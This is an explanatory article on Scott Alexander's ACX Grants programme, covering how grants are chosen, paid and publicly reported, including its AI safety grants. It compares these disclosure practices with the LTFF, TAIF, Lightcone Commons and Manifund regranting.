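# ACX Grants results posts and the practice of publicly naming grantees

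## How ACX Grants works and where its money comes from

Scott Alexander is an American psychiatrist and essayist whose blog, Astral Codex Ten, covers medicine, genetics, economics, politics and artificial intelligence. In 2021 he started ACX Grants, a programme through which the blog's readers apply for grants, usually of $5,000 to $50,000, for charitable or scientific projects. At the end of each round, Alexander publishes a post naming nearly every recipient, with the amount and a few sentences on what the project is and why he funded it. He has published three such posts, in December 2021, February 2024 and October 2025. The projects range from antiparasitic drugs to land-tax software, and a minority concern AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm.

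Alexander calls ACX Grants a microgrants programme, meaning that the funder makes many modest awards based on short applications. In the 2021 call, he compared the programme to a grant from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, but with minimal paperwork and much less money and prestige. He borrowed his justification from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which charities do the most good. The argument is that governments and billionaires already fund the large and obvious opportunities, so a moderately wealthy donor can do more by betting early on projects too small or too odd for them to notice. Some of those projects would reach a limited goal with the seed money, and others would produce first results to show a bigger funder.

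The 2021 call was open to applicants without an academic post or a record of past successes. Alexander was also willing to pay for career development, though he set a high bar. Michael Todhunter, for example, was nearing the end of a postdoctoral job when he received $40,000 to continue automating tests of cell culture media, work he described as "unsexy". In *ACX Grants Results*, the post that closed the 2021 round, Alexander estimated that the money would last Todhunter a few months.

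In the 2021 call, Alexander described his programme as "total 100% plagiarism" of three others: Fast Grants, run by the economist Tyler Cowen and the technology founder Patrick Collison; Helium Grants, from the writer Nadia Eghbal; and the grant rounds of EA Funds, a group of donor-supported funds within effective altruism. He expected to reach new applicants, since many of his readers had good projects and had never heard of the other programmes.

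The money could instead have gone to a charity with a known record. In *So You Want To Run A Microgrants Program*, his 2022 retrospective, Alexander calculated that the first round's $1.5 million might have saved 300 lives through the Against Malaria Foundation, at about $5,000 each. He thought the experiment was worthwhile partly because staff at large foundations told him they were shorter of good opportunities than of money, and a call on his blog might find people those foundations would otherwise never meet. He also conceded that he had made some grants because they were "cool", and that these would probably do less good than spending the same money on malaria nets.

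### From application to results post

A round opens with a blog post that links to an application form. Alexander expected the form to take about 15 minutes in 2021 and 15 to 30 minutes in the two later rounds. Specialists then read the applications in their own subjects, mostly as volunteers. For the 2025 round, Alexander published a separate form for would-be evaluators and told them to expect one or two proposals each. According to *ACX Grants Results 2025*, he never called on about a hundred of the people who volunteered, because no proposal clearly matched their expertise. An evaluator with questions may email or phone the applicant, which should take another 15 to 30 minutes.

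ACX Grants involves a small circle of people, some of whom have held more than one role. Nuño Sempere, Trevor Klee and Stuart Buck all received grants in 2021 and evaluated applications in 2025. Sempere received a second grant in 2025, and a company belonging to Misha Gurevich received a grant that year too. Gurevich had evaluated applications in all three rounds and given money to the first. For both of these grants, Alexander disclosed the conflict of interest in the published entry and brought in an outside funder to share the cost.

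Alexander has the final say on which projects get grants. In 2021 he wrote that he had made all the final decisions and that nobody should blame the evaluators if he got something wrong. In his account of the 2025 round, evaluators discussed a shortlist and helped settle the final list, but Manifund, the charity that pays the grants, still describes them as selected by him.

Winners hear by email before the results are published. In *Open Thread 401*, Alexander planned to email the 2025 winners around the start of October and publish the list in the middle of the month. When the list appeared, 40 of the 42 grantees had confirmed that they still wanted the money, and the other two had until 1 November to get in touch. The 2021 results were less settled when they were published. Several funders had increased their contributions at the last minute, so some grantees might be listed with a larger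 sum than their email had stated. Alexander put the chance that he would have to cut some amounts at under 5 per cent.

Absence from the list is weak evidence against a project. Alexander turned down some 2021 applications because he couldn't find anyone qualified to judge them, and others because a reviewer feared that success might help terrorists or dictators. He passed some, including nearly all those on AI, to funders that seemed a better match. In 2025 he again cited a lack of money and a lack of in-depth evaluation, along with complicated conflicts of interest.

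A rejected application could still reach other funders. The 2021 form had one box that let Alexander forward the application to foundations and wealthy donors, and another that let him publish a description of it on the blog with the applicant's contact details. About 500 of the 656 applicants agreed to publication.

Grantees have few obligations. Alexander may send them another short form every few years. In 2025 he published *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates*, a follow-up on the first two rounds.

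### Payment before and after Manifund

In December 2021 Alexander announced the winners before he knew how to pay them. PayPal's fees of 2 to 3 per cent would have taken at least $1,000 out of a $50,000 grant. Banks capped the size of wire transfers, and sometimes his own bank told him a recipient's account did not exist. The Centre for Effective Altruism, a charity, agreed to take over the payments, and EA Funds staff handled most of the financial infrastructure.

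This solved the mechanical problem but created legal ones. A tax-deductible charity could not readily pay for political activism, or for things that were hard to explain to the government, such as a researcher's time off to rethink a career, so Alexander had to handle those grants himself. Donors also may not direct such a charity's grants, so he had to fund his share separately instead of adding it to the shared fund.

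Manifund has handled payments since the 2024 round, with a few exceptions, and usually pays grantees by bank wire. Before that, Alexander had to improvise ways to pay them. Manifund is a charitable spin-off of Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company whose founders received $20,000 in the 2021 round.

The change also means that each round appears on Manifund as well as on the blog, with a page for each participating project. After the 2024 results, Alexander used *Open Thread 315* to send readers to these pages to learn more, comment and donate to projects that needed more money. The blog has a paragraph by Alexander on each grantee, and the Manifund pages stay open to new donors after the round has closed.

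For applicants who missed out in 2024, Manifund ran what it calls an impact market. Manifund's *ACX Grants 2024* (2024) explains that investors pay for a project now in exchange for a stake in any prize that a philanthropic funder later awards it for succeeding. The prices were meant to reflect risk. Alexander's *Apply For An ACX Grant (2024)* gives the example of a conference with a 50 per cent chance of going well. A funder who would have granted it $20,000 in advance would instead pay the investor $40,000 after it went well, which is the original sum divided by the probability of success.

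The terms for grantees have also changed. In 2021 Alexander understood that he would owe gift tax and the winners would owe nothing. In the 2024 and 2025 calls he told US applicants to expect the grants to be taxed as ordinary income, which makes a $50,000 grant worth noticeably less to an individual living on it. The 2025 call also experimented with SAFEs, standard start-up contracts that give a funder a claim on future shares. Some earlier grantees had become valuable companies, and Alexander wanted part of any such gain to pay for later rounds. Applicants could opt out if they had a good reason, and he counted being nervous about the paperwork as one.

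### The money

Alexander has committed between $200,000 and $250,000 of his own money to each round. In 2021 he said the money came from blog subscriptions, unsolicited gifts from rich patrons and the sale of a blog post as an NFT, a digital collectible. He later explained more fully that readers had sent him cryptocurrency or advised him to buy it, that some of it rose in value, and that he reinvested the proceeds in AI stocks, which also rose. He considers this money unearned. In 2025 he thought it would last about five more rounds at the current rate.

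Most of the money has come from people other than Alexander. Outside funders added $1.3 million in 2021, but only Gurevich and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, let Alexander publish their names. While planning the second round, Alexander used *Open Thread 300* to ask anyone who might give $50,000 or more to contact him. He credited six donors by name or pseudonym in 2024 and six in 2025, while others stayed anonymous. Some of the 2024 donors gave hundreds of thousands of dollars each, according to *ACX Grants Results 2024*.

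| Round | Applications | Grants | Money planned | Money raised | Sum of listed grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 656 | 38 listed | $250,000, plus an open amount from others | About $1.5 million | $1,648,500 |
| 2024 | No figure given | 33 listed | $320,000 | No figure given | $1,309,000 |
| 2025 | 654 | 42 funded, 39 listed | About $1 million | No figure given | $1,645,000 |

The last column is the sum of the amounts printed in each results post. The 2021 sum is about $100,000 more than the $1.55 million total of Alexander's own money and outside contributions. He did not explain the difference, though contributions were still changing when he published. For the 2024 round, Alexander expected to make 10 to 15 grants but listed 33, worth four times the planned budget. The average listed grant has been near $40,000 in every round. About one applicant in sixteen received money in 2021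 and 2025, the years with known application counts.

In the 2025 results post, Alexander expected the next round to begin in late 2026 or early 2027. By April 2026, he was describing the date in *Open Thread 428* as "provisionally next winter". He was spending part of that year evaluating applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a funder associated with the investor Jaan Tallinn. He gave no disclosure terms with the provisional date.

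### How firm the judgments are

Results posts give short and often confident reasons for choosing grantees. The 2022 retrospective gives the fullest account of how Alexander made those choices. He described having a month or two to rank 656 proposals with almost nothing in common. He could not say whether simulations of possible antibiotics were worth more than a book on gender norms, and he doubted he could have settled even the antibiotics question in that time.

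So Alexander relied on evaluators, and for biology he had enough of them to compare their ratings. The five were a former girlfriend who worked in biotech, two of her friends, a commenter on the blog and someone he had once met at a party. Their ratings correlated with one another at 0.55, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, while his own guesses correlated with theirs at 0.15. He concluded that the evaluators were picking up something real that he could not see.

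The conclusion is reasonable but limited. If 0.55 is the average over all pairs, the standard formula for pooled ratings, *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) with *k* = 5 evaluators and *r* = 0.55, gives 0.86. This is the expected correlation between this panel's average score and that of a second panel like it. Averaging can't help when an evaluator works alone, and in 2021 animal welfare, forecasting and global health had one named specialist each. Agreement also doesn't prove accuracy. Three of the five biologists had reached Alexander through the same friendship, so they may have shared tastes as well as knowledge, and nobody could yet know which projects would succeed.

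Three proposals received the highest possible rating from one evaluator and the lowest possible from another, a disagreement that average ratings don't show. Sometimes the two evaluators disagreed about the science. In other cases they agreed about what a project would make possible with viruses, but one of them was worried about bioterrorism.

A good scientific review could also miss problems outside the science. The biology panel had recommended one group whose science looked sound, but Alexander's friend Misha, an angel investor, asked why it needed Alexander's money. An incubator known for funding its teams well had backed the group some years earlier, and an impressive executive had since disappeared from the group's reports. Misha guessed that the insiders had lost faith. Alexander had not thought to look for this, and he recruited Misha as an evaluator.

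The dollar amounts rest on equally rough judgments. Alexander had announced a ceiling of $50,000 to $100,000, and many applicants asked for that much, whether they needed less or could have used ten times more. Near the end, he cut the five or six grants he believed in least, which he suspected he had included only to spread money across many causes. He moved all of that money to a group developing oxfendazole, a drug against parasitic worms. Most of his evaluators had rated the project the most promising, and its $150,000 grant became the largest of the round.

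## What the results posts disclose and what they leave out

In the 2021 results post's entry on the $150,000 oxfendazole grant, Alexander wrote that several hundred million children have parasitic worms, that the charity evaluator GiveWell endorses deworming, and that the drug had done well in early studies. He did not say how the grant had reached that amount, and he left out the evaluators' ratings and the late cuts to other grants, which readers learned about from his 2022 retrospective. When he publishes his reason for a grant, he gives a short case for the project and need not explain how he chose the recipient or the sum.

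### One entry in detail

Adam Morris's 2025 entry is fairly typical. It opens with his name, the amount ($15,000) and the purpose, which is to train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, to report honestly on how they make decisions. Alexander then cites early results from Morris and his collaborators against the conventional view that these models can't introspect and don't even consistently know they are chatbots unless a prompt reminds them. Their models could sometimes explain how past fine-tuning, a further round of training on chosen examples, had changed the relative value they gave to different goods. Because researchers choose the fine-tuning, they have some idea of the right explanation and can check the model's answer. There was also some evidence that training improves this ability.

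Morris wants to build a benchmark, or standard test, for introspection and see what happens when he trains models to do well on it. Alexander is funding the work because he thinks it could supplement interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He thinks it could also make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully how it reached its answer, and help with questions about AI consciousness. The entry ends with Morris's email address and a request for collaborators who have worked on technical AI safety.

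Alexander discloses a good deal in six sentences, but he leaves out what the $15,000 buys, how long it should last, how much Morris asked for, and whether anyone else is paying him. He also doesn't raise the obvious worry that a model trained on an introspection test might get better at the test without getting better at introspecting. At the end of the post he thanks three AI evaluators, Oli Habryka, Sydney von Arx and Jake Mendel, but he doesn't say which of them read this application or what they thought of it.

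Alexander follows no fixed template, and elsewhere he includes some of these missing details. Lewis Wall's $50,000 grant pays for a giant commercial mixer to make therapeutic peanut butter in Ethiopia, and for some of the ingredients and distribution. In 2021 Alexander told readers he regretted giving Alfonso Escudero's platform for scientific collaboration only the minimum, $75,000.

### Doubts, stated and unstated

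Some entries are much franker than Morris's. In 2024 Alexander gave Samuel Celarek $20,000 to compare the success rates of IVF clinics, and told readers that his evaluators had disagreed about whether this was an effective charitable cause. He funded it because people he trusted had strongly recommended the team, because the work might lead to a few dozen to a few thousand extra, well-loved children, and because wider use of IVF would help reproductive technologies such as embryo screening. Since he listed these reasons, readers who object to embryo screening can see how much of the case depends on it.

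The same post lists a $20,000 grant for drones that hunt mosquitoes. The applicant calculated that a $300 drone could clear a city block in ten minutes, and Alexander admitted that his evaluators didn't know enough about drones to check this fully. Alexander also gave Mark Webb $5,000 to study buying land for tenant farmers, though he said he was "a little skeptical". Another $1,000 went to a campaign against a law that returns runaway minors to their families. Alexander said some friends had chipped in to fund it as a birthday present for a mutual friend.

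Will Jarvis and Lars Doucet received $55,000 to build an automated model of land values for two Pennsylvania counties, so that officials could tax land more accurately. In his 2021 entry on the grant, Alexander objected that the counties could decline to change their taxes even if the software worked perfectly. He funded the project because he trusted Doucet's judgment and thought a think tank might grow out of it.

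Other entries state neither a doubt about the grant nor a reason for it. The 2025 entry for Felix Nwose's $10,000 grant has one sentence on his background and his plan to teach Nigerian fish farmers better techniques. The absence of a stated doubt doesn't show that the evaluators agreed. Alexander didn't identify the three proposals his 2021 evaluators disagreed about most, or say whether he had funded any of them.

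### AI safety across the rounds

The 2021 post has no entry that Alexander labelled as AI safety. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one of the EA Funds, had volunteered to judge every application connected with AI or with the effective altruist and rationalist communities, and he passed these on without considering them further. He later explained that AI safety had several very rich backers at the time, so a good project could probably find money elsewhere. If a global poverty proposal was equally good, he thought he should fund it and ask the LTFF to pay for the AI one. Another person offered to fund whatever the LTFF turned down.

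The LTFF hadn't yet decided on the applications referred to it when Alexander published the results, and he promised to tell readers the outcome later. His follow-up posts in 2022 and 2025 don't identify any grants the LTFF made from these applications.

The round still supported some AI safety work. One entry describes a $5,000 grant to "D", a doctoral student who needed money to travel to interviews for computer science professorships. Alexander mentioned only D's interest in effective altruism and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival). A year later, *ACX Grants Project Updates* disclosed that D had wanted an academic post in which to work on AI safety. It also reported a grant to Luca De Leo, who was starting out in AI safety research and whose name had not appeared in the results. Anyone counting AI safety grants from the 2021 post alone would therefore miss at least two.

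Before the 2024 round, Alexander wrote that he was hesitant to fund AI safety himself because he found the projects hard to judge and saw potential conflicts of interest. In the results, he told several applicants in AI alignment (trying to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that he hadn't been able to evaluate them fully, and suggested they apply to an OpenAI grants programme instead.

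Alexander then broke his own rule twice. Chris Lakin and Evan Miyazono received $40,000 in connection with the Conceptual Boundaries Workshop, a meeting of AI safety researchers. The workshop was already funded, and they planned to pass the money on to promising research by participants. Alexander said he made the grant because his evaluators liked the pair and regranting would spare him from choosing the projects. As a result, his readers learned who would distribute the money but not who would ultimately receive it.

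The other exception was $59,000 to Esben Kran for Apart Research, which Alexander described as "another group that incubates and facilitates AI alignment researchers". The rest of the entry is a joke about sticking to his rule from now on. This is the largest alignment grant he has listed, and he gave no reason for it, although he wrote a full paragraph about a $5,000 study of land reform.

His rule seems to have applied more to research than to persuasion. In 2024 he also gave $32,000 to Tarbell Voices, a journalism programme focused on AI, and $65,000 to Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors, an Australian advocacy group whose work included AI safety.

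By 2025 the rule had disappeared without explanation. Besides the three AI evaluators, Alexander thanked the AI safety researchers Neel Nanda and Alex Turner as outside consultants. At least five grantees, including Morris, worked on how AI systems behave or how governments should handle them. David Rozado, a professor, received $50,000 to study political bias in language models. One of his measures is whether a model judges a study's methods consistently when the results favour different political views. Alexander's reason is that people may soon ask AI for original economic analysis and will need to know whether they can trust it.

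The strangest of the five grants gave Aaron Silverbook $5,000 for the computing needed to produce roughly five thousand AI-written novels about well-behaved AI, at about a dollar each. Some critics argue that language models learn from what people write, so writing too much about dangerous AI might help bring it about. Alexander had helped write a sceptical reply containing the joke that a few thousand books about well-behaved AI would then solve the alignment problem, and Silverbook offered to produce them. Alexander funded the project "on the off chance that this helps" and hadn't yet worked out how to get the books into any model's training data.

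The other two grants were for policy work. Good Ancestors received another $65,000, and Alexander now called it one of Australia's most influential AI safety organisations. He added that Australia is a good base for reaching small Pacific states, which together have many votes at the United Nations. Bengusu Ozcan received $30,000 for work at the Center for Future Generations, which writes scenarios about advanced AI and explains them to EU policymakers. The money covers facilities, overheads and a data dashboard.

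Together these five grants come to $165,000, a tenth of the money listed in 2025. The total would be higher if it included the $24,000 Alejandro Acelas received for an AI tool that screens customers ordering DNA, but that project is closer to biosecurity. On a narrow count, research on AI systems received less money than in the round when Alexander was trying to avoid it. Morris, Rozado and Silverbook received $70,000 in total, compared with $99,000 for Apart and the workshop in that round.

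### Missing names and missing grants

Alexander names most recipients in full, and the exceptions take several forms. An organisation's name counts as a name in this table.

| | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries in the results post | 38 | 33 | 39 |
| Recipient under initials | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| Recipient under a pseudonym | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Named recipient, project details withheld | 0 | 0 | 1 |
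| Grants with no entry | At least 2 | None known | 3 |
| Listed money under initials or a pseudonym | $237,000 (14%) | $97,000 (7%) | $50,000 (3%) |

Alexander gave no reason for withholding the names of seven of the eleven recipients listed under initials. The other four include "M", whose team received $100,000 in 2021 for a project on "spellchecking" tissues with the gene-editing tool CRISPR and didn't want all the details public. "G" received $50,000 in 2025 for a secret project to spare the mice that people raise as snake food. Alexander explained the problem at length but withheld her solution. He named Jacob Witten and disclosed his $80,000 grant, but said only that his work was on mRNA for lung disease.

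The remaining two recipients are politicians or would-be politicians. "S" received $10,000 in 2021 and "C" received $10,000 in 2024, each to support his political career. Alexander joked both times that his first contribution to the man's career was not naming him. This implies that public support from Alexander could hurt a candidate, which is a sensible reason for discretion if true. But voters have a stronger interest in knowing who funds a politician than who funds a beetle breeder, and the entries omit the country, the party, the office and what the money bought. In his 2025 follow-up, Alexander reported that C still thought it unwise to reveal more.

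Three of the 42 grants in 2025 have no entry in the results post. Alexander explained that a few projects were so secret that he didn't have permission to share their existence, and promised to mention them as they became public. Of the two grantees who had yet to confirm, Lewis Wall and "Nishank B.", only Wall has an entry. Nishank B.'s project may be one of the secret ones, or Alexander may have left it out for another reason.

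The table may overstate the move towards openness because it leaves out these three grants. The share of listed money under initials or a pseudonym fell from 14 per cent to 3 per cent, but if the three missing grants were of average size, about 10 per cent of the 2025 money went to recipients without a full public entry. Alexander may have been leaving out secret projects that he would once have listed under an initial.

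The 2021 results post left out at least two grants, De Leo's and one for a typist to help the Israeli mathematician Saharon Shelah prepare handwritten results for publication. An anonymous outside funder paid for both, and Alexander added them to his numbered list a year later.

Some of the anonymity was also temporary. The 2022 follow-up named three of the seven grantees listed by initials in 2021. "L" was Lucas Kirschman, who breeds beetles that can digest plastic, and one of the two grantees called "D" was David Bahry, who studies the evolution of ageing. "NA", who had received $90,000 for a year of his time, was Nathan Ashby. The initials had done little to conceal his identity, because Alexander had described him as an Australian political operative and given the name he used in the blog's comments. Alexander named him again in the 2024 results when he introduced Sadler, the colleague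 who would continue Ashby's work. The other four, including the AI safety professor, were still unnamed in the 2025 follow-up.

The blog lists a $60,000 grant in 2024 to "EN" for research on viruses that kill bacteria, but Manifund's public page for the same grant gives his full name. Alexander linked to Manifund's list from the results post, so readers who followed the link could find the name. It is unclear whether EN minded. A grantee with a serious reason to stay anonymous would need more than an agreement with the blog.

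The two lists also divide the grants differently. Jordan Braunstein and Tetra Jones share one $34,000 entry on the blog but have separate Manifund pages. Manifund counts 33 grants, the same number as the blog, so at least one of the blog's entries has no Manifund page.

### Donors, evaluators and conflicts of interest

Alexander treats donors and evaluators differently from grantees. He names donors and evaluators once they have agreed, and some never agree. In 2021 his evaluator for politics appeared only as "[anonymous]", so for the grant to S, readers don't know the recipient, the politics evaluator or whose money it was. In 2024 Alexander sent small batches of applications to a few dozen other people he didn't list. In 2025 he was still collecting permissions when he published the results, and he put "et al" after several groups of evaluators.

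Even the named donors are hard to connect with particular projects, because Alexander normally thanks them as a group, so readers can't check whether a donor had a personal or business interest in a grantee. The same problem limits his handling of the two conflicts of interest declared in 2025, over the grants to Misha Gurevich and Nuño Sempere. An outside funder shared the cost of those grants, but he didn't name the funder.

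Alexander's other notes on conflicts of interest are informal. In 2021 he gave $6,000 to Erik Mohlhenrich's journal Seeds of Science, and mentioned that Mohlhenrich had praised the blog's reader surveys in an article and that an outside reviewer had made most of the decision. In the same post he announced $100,000 towards a biosecurity centre at Stanford, and joked that the shortage of such centres on the West Coast was keeping the biosecurity student he was dating 3,000 miles away. He didn't say whether he had considered this a conflict. He did recuse himself from one application that round after discovering that it came from someone he had recently dated.

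A subtler problem arises when a grant extends work Alexander was involved in. In Ozcan's entry, he wrote that the American reception of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had encouraged him to fund similar work in Europe. The AI Futures Project produced that scenario, and in Silverbook's entry he describes himself as a member of the group. There is no sign that he stood to gain from Ozcan's grant, but he was funding an extension of work he had helped to start, and readers have to combine the two entries to notice.

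### What happens to rejected applications

The results posts don't list rejected applicants, and Alexander explains rejections only in general terms. The 2021 call offered applicants two optional routes to other funders, ACX Grants + for private forwarding and ACX Grants ++ for publication on the blog. The applications cleared for publication ran to about 1,500 pages, and when the results came out Alexander was still wondering how to fit them on a blog.

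In 2024 the impact market took over this public role, and Manifund lists 53 projects under it. Alexander first presented it as voluntary except for applicants in AI safety and effective altruist community-building, whose projects he was reluctant to fund himself. Manifund later described it as an option for all applicants he hadn't funded directly. Organisers planned to screen out projects that risked severe harm, a danger Alexander considered especially serious in AI safety and community-building. The 2025 call had no public route for new applicants who didn't receive grants, though Alexander still hoped to interest investors and other charities in some of them privately.

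### A practice without a stated principle

Alexander has published three calls, three results posts, a retrospective and two follow-ups, but he doesn't argue in any of them that funders should name the people they pay. He comes closest in the retrospective, where he lists his "prejudices and heuristics" and writes that the more an applicant asks for secrecy, the less likely the proposal is to contain anything worth stealing. That is a rule of thumb for judging applications, and he has funded secretive projects in every round.

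Alexander has thought more about how a grant affects other people's opinion of the grantee. Some applicants in 2024 wanted only the prestige and contacts, not money. He tried to accept them only if he would also have funded them, because approving everyone would make the signal less valuable. In 2025 he invited such people to apply for $1, and warned that this might be harder to get than $5,000. A grant can carry prestige only if other people hear about it, so the policy assumes some publicity. His reasoning supports choosing grantees carefully, but it doesn't require a public list, because grantees could announce their own awards.

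In the 2025 call, Alexander also doesn't tell applicants that he will publish grantees' names, or how to ask him not to. He links to the earlier results, so a careful applicant could work out what to expect. Anyone who wanted to stay anonymous could point to eleven sets of initials and a pseudonym as precedents, but would have to negotiate the terms with him.

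## How other funders of AI safety work report their grants

In November 2021, a month before Alexander published his first ACX Grants results, EA Funds told applicants that they no longer had to agree to public reporting of their grants. The change covered the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which was evaluating the AI applications Alexander had forwarded. A researcher who applied to ACX Grants could therefore be funded by the LTFF and choose whether the grant was reported publicly.

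### Why the LTFF made reports optional

The LTFF's managers had once explained their grants at length. In *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions*, they announced that they were splitting with a sister fund the cost of Lucius Caviola's two-year postdoc at Harvard on the psychology of effective altruism, because part of the research suited that fund better. They added that an academic they trusted had a good impression of him. This is about as much as Alexander tells his readers, and it has the same weakness, since nobody outside the fund could check what the academic thought.

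By 2021 several people had told the LTFF's managers that they weren't applying because they didn't want a public report. Some worried about their job prospects. Others might need money for mental health support and not want that widely known. The manager who explained the decision wanted the LTFF to become the default funder for individuals and new organisations, and thought funding more people was worth the loss of transparency.

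Some donors disagreed. One suggested that the Long-Term Future Fund hide names but report private grants by category, for instance $100,000 in a quarter for the mental health of individuals. This donor doubted that such grants were the best way to improve the long-term future and would be less likely to give if the fund made them. Another donor might be more likely to give, but neither could tell whether the fund made such grants unless it reported the categories. The manager liked the idea but wanted grantees to be able to opt out of even a broad category. The fund had tried anonymous reports before, and the manager thought even those had been more detailed than people would like.

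A new head of EA Funds later gave donors a different assurance, that the organisation referred private grants to private funders so ordinary donations wouldn't pay for projects donors could barely see. The new head also thought the funds best suited people who were happy to rely on the managers' judgment. A critic replied that Giving What We Can, which advises donors, was recommending the funds to most people, who have no way to judge the managers. The complaints grew sharper after FTX collapsed, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a major donor to effective altruist causes.

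Public reports are meant to give new donors a way to start trusting the managers. An appeal to the managers' judgment doesn't do that, though it works for donors who already know them.

### What grantees chose

In the LTFF's payout report for May 2023 to March 2024, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues counted 25 grantees, whose grants totalled $790,251, who asked for anonymised reports. Another 13, whose grants totalled $529,819, asked for no public report.

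The report has two possible totals to set this against, $6,290,550 recommended and $5,363,105 paid out. The entries themselves point to the second. There are 129 of them, and adding the 13 unreported grants makes 142, one more than the 141 grants the fund paid and well below the 159 it approved. The amounts come to about $5.5 million, which is also closer to the money paid out. The share is therefore:

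(790,251 + 529,819) / 5,363,105 = 24.6 per cent

The share of grant money without a named recipient may be more than a quarter. Zhang and colleagues list 25 anonymous entries that add up to $1,008,613, about $218,000 more than the total they state. One of these awards, for $127,000, is dated April 2024, just after the reporting period, but that explains only part of the gap. Based on the listed amounts, the share is about 28 per cent, compared with an estimated share of about 10 per cent for the 2025 round of ACX Grants.

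Donors can still learn a good deal from anonymised grants, because the fund published the amount, purpose and month of each. One unnamed person received $2,200 to visit a research group at MIT, and another received $115,000 towards a master's degree at New York University. The largest grant on the list, $275,000 for a platform for interpretability research, also went to an unnamed recipient.

Donors know only the number and total value of the 13 unreported grants, which average about $41,000 each. The donor who worried about mental health grants in 2021 still couldn't tell whether the 13 included any. The count also suggests that the LTFF paid for these grants itself, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier assurance about private funders.

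### Reasons without names, and names without reasons

Linchuan Zhang, the report's main author, and colleagues wrote up seven grants in detail. One of them gave $17,000 to an anonymous recipient studying the security of new biotechnology. Zhang had consulted an academic in the field and then checked the reasoning with a second biosecurity researcher. Both liked the approach and the applicant. Zhang thought it might be the fund's best biosecurity grant of the year, but worried about the risks of the work and about relying so heavily on advisers.

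The LTFF named John Wentworth as the recipient of $200,000 for a year of alignment research but gave no reason for the grant, so donors learned less about why it had backed him than about why it had backed an unnamed biosecurity researcher. Most entries for named grantees also give no reason. They briefly describe the grant's purpose, usually with text taken from the grantee's application.

The detailed write-ups are franker than most of Alexander's. Alignment Ecosystem Development, which maintains websites for people entering AI safety, received $99,330 after the managers voted on the grant, although two of the three who examined it closely weren't convinced it was good enough. Zhang and colleagues explained that the fund leaned towards a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, on the theory that backing strong individual enthusiasm leads to more big successes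 than backing mild agreement. They also told donors that Robert Miles, who received $121,575 for his educational work, had produced no new videos for a year before a recent long one. They warned that the highlighted grants were probably not typical.

By then, Zhang had become slightly more sceptical of anonymous grants. Anonymity was meant for sensitive personal circumstances and, less often, dangerous information. Zhang suspected that some grantees now chose it because having a public funding source "can be annoying", which was understandable for each of them but left everyone else less informed. Another manager disagreed with Zhang.

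If everyone who accepted a public report would have applied anyway, the policy brought in at most 38 of the 141 grants. Nobody knows how many of those 38 would have applied under the old rules, so the figures don't show how much the fund gained by becoming less transparent.

### After the LTFF

The LTFF's managers announced in August 2026 that they were stepping back and closing the fund, which had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million since 2017. They believed donors had trusted them personally, so they didn't want to hand the fund's name to a new team. The outgoing head also wrote that some of the most exciting grants, such as those to individuals or for work close to policy, had created legal and reputational risks for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which houses EA Funds.

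EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) on 11 August, according to the EA Forum post *Transformative AI Fund* (2026). The fund promises to be "transparent by default". It will list public grants in a database and publish quarterly reports that give totals by cause and grant size and explain representative grants. Private grants will stay out of the database but count towards the totals.

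This is close to what the donor proposed in 2021. If the categories match, a reader can subtract the public grants from the total for each cause to see how much private money went there. However, if a category had only one private grant, this would reveal its exact size. An LTFF grantee could ask to be left out of the report, whereas TAIF will keep a grant private when it and the grantee both conclude that the work shouldn't be public.

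EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund (TAIF) promised its first quarterly report by the end of 2026. In August, the fund's page, *Transformative AI Fund*, listed no payout report. Giving What We Can doesn't yet recommend TAIF. Its page *Effective Altruism Funds* lists TAIF as a programme donors can support but states that Giving What We Can hasn't yet evaluated it.

The LTFF's managers planned to distribute up to three quarters of its remaining money themselves, mainly through Lightcone Commons, a platform on which several funders share applications and costs. Oliver Habryka, who launched the platform, was an LTFF manager and one of Alexander's AI evaluators in 2025. Lightcone waived its fees on the LTFF's money to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

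Habryka (2026), in *Lightcone Commons*, explains how the platform splits a project's funding among funders. Evaluators rank projects, and funders either follow an evaluator's ranking or make their own. If one funder would give a project up to $100,000 and another up to $150,000, they share the first $100,000 in proportion to their budgets and the second pays the remaining $50,000. He expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million, including about $2 million from the LTFF.

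A grant made through Lightcone Commons can have several funders and evaluators. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*, funders can publish the grants they make, and evaluators can publish their rankings with each project's name and funding. The guidance doesn't mention a way for grantees to opt out. Funders and evaluators may also reveal that someone applied. In 2021, by contrast, Alexander asked applicants before publishing their proposals. Applicants to Lightcone Commons can leave out highly sensitive information and ask evaluators to contact them about it.

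Lightcone Commons has finished its first round and published a report on what it funded. In later rounds, the people who back a grant will still largely determine how much the public learns about it.

### Naming the person who chose

Manifund also runs a regranting programme, which gives budgets to individuals, called regrantors, who choose which projects to fund. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* covers 331 grants worth $5.1 million. For the latest annual cycle, it lists the month, project, amount and regrantor's name for every grant.

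Alexander's posts don't show which evaluator supported which project. On Manifund, readers can see that Neel Nanda gave $200,000 to Forethought, a group that studies the transition to very advanced AI, and that he had asked the group to apply. Lauren Mangla gave $50,000 to Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, and disclosed that her employer was working with it on new projects. But not every grant is explained. Mangla's $30,000 grant for research on acausal interactions, in which AI systems take account of one another without communicating, appears without an explanation. Readers also learn little about the recipient from some project titles, such as "General Career Support", for which Joel Becker gave $38,000.

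The table compares the funders whose rules are clearest.

| | Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Reason | Can the grantee opt out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACX Grants | Nearly always named | Yes | Nearly always | Usually, in a few sentences | By private arrangement |
| LTFF, 2023–24 | Named unless the grantee objected | Yes, except for 13 grants | Yes, except for 13 grants | For seven grants | Yes, from the name or the whole entry |
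| TAIF, as promised | Named in a database | Yes | Yes | For representative grants | If the fund agrees |
| Manifund regranting | Project title, sometimes without a name | Yes | Yes | Often, from a named regrantor | Every grant appears |
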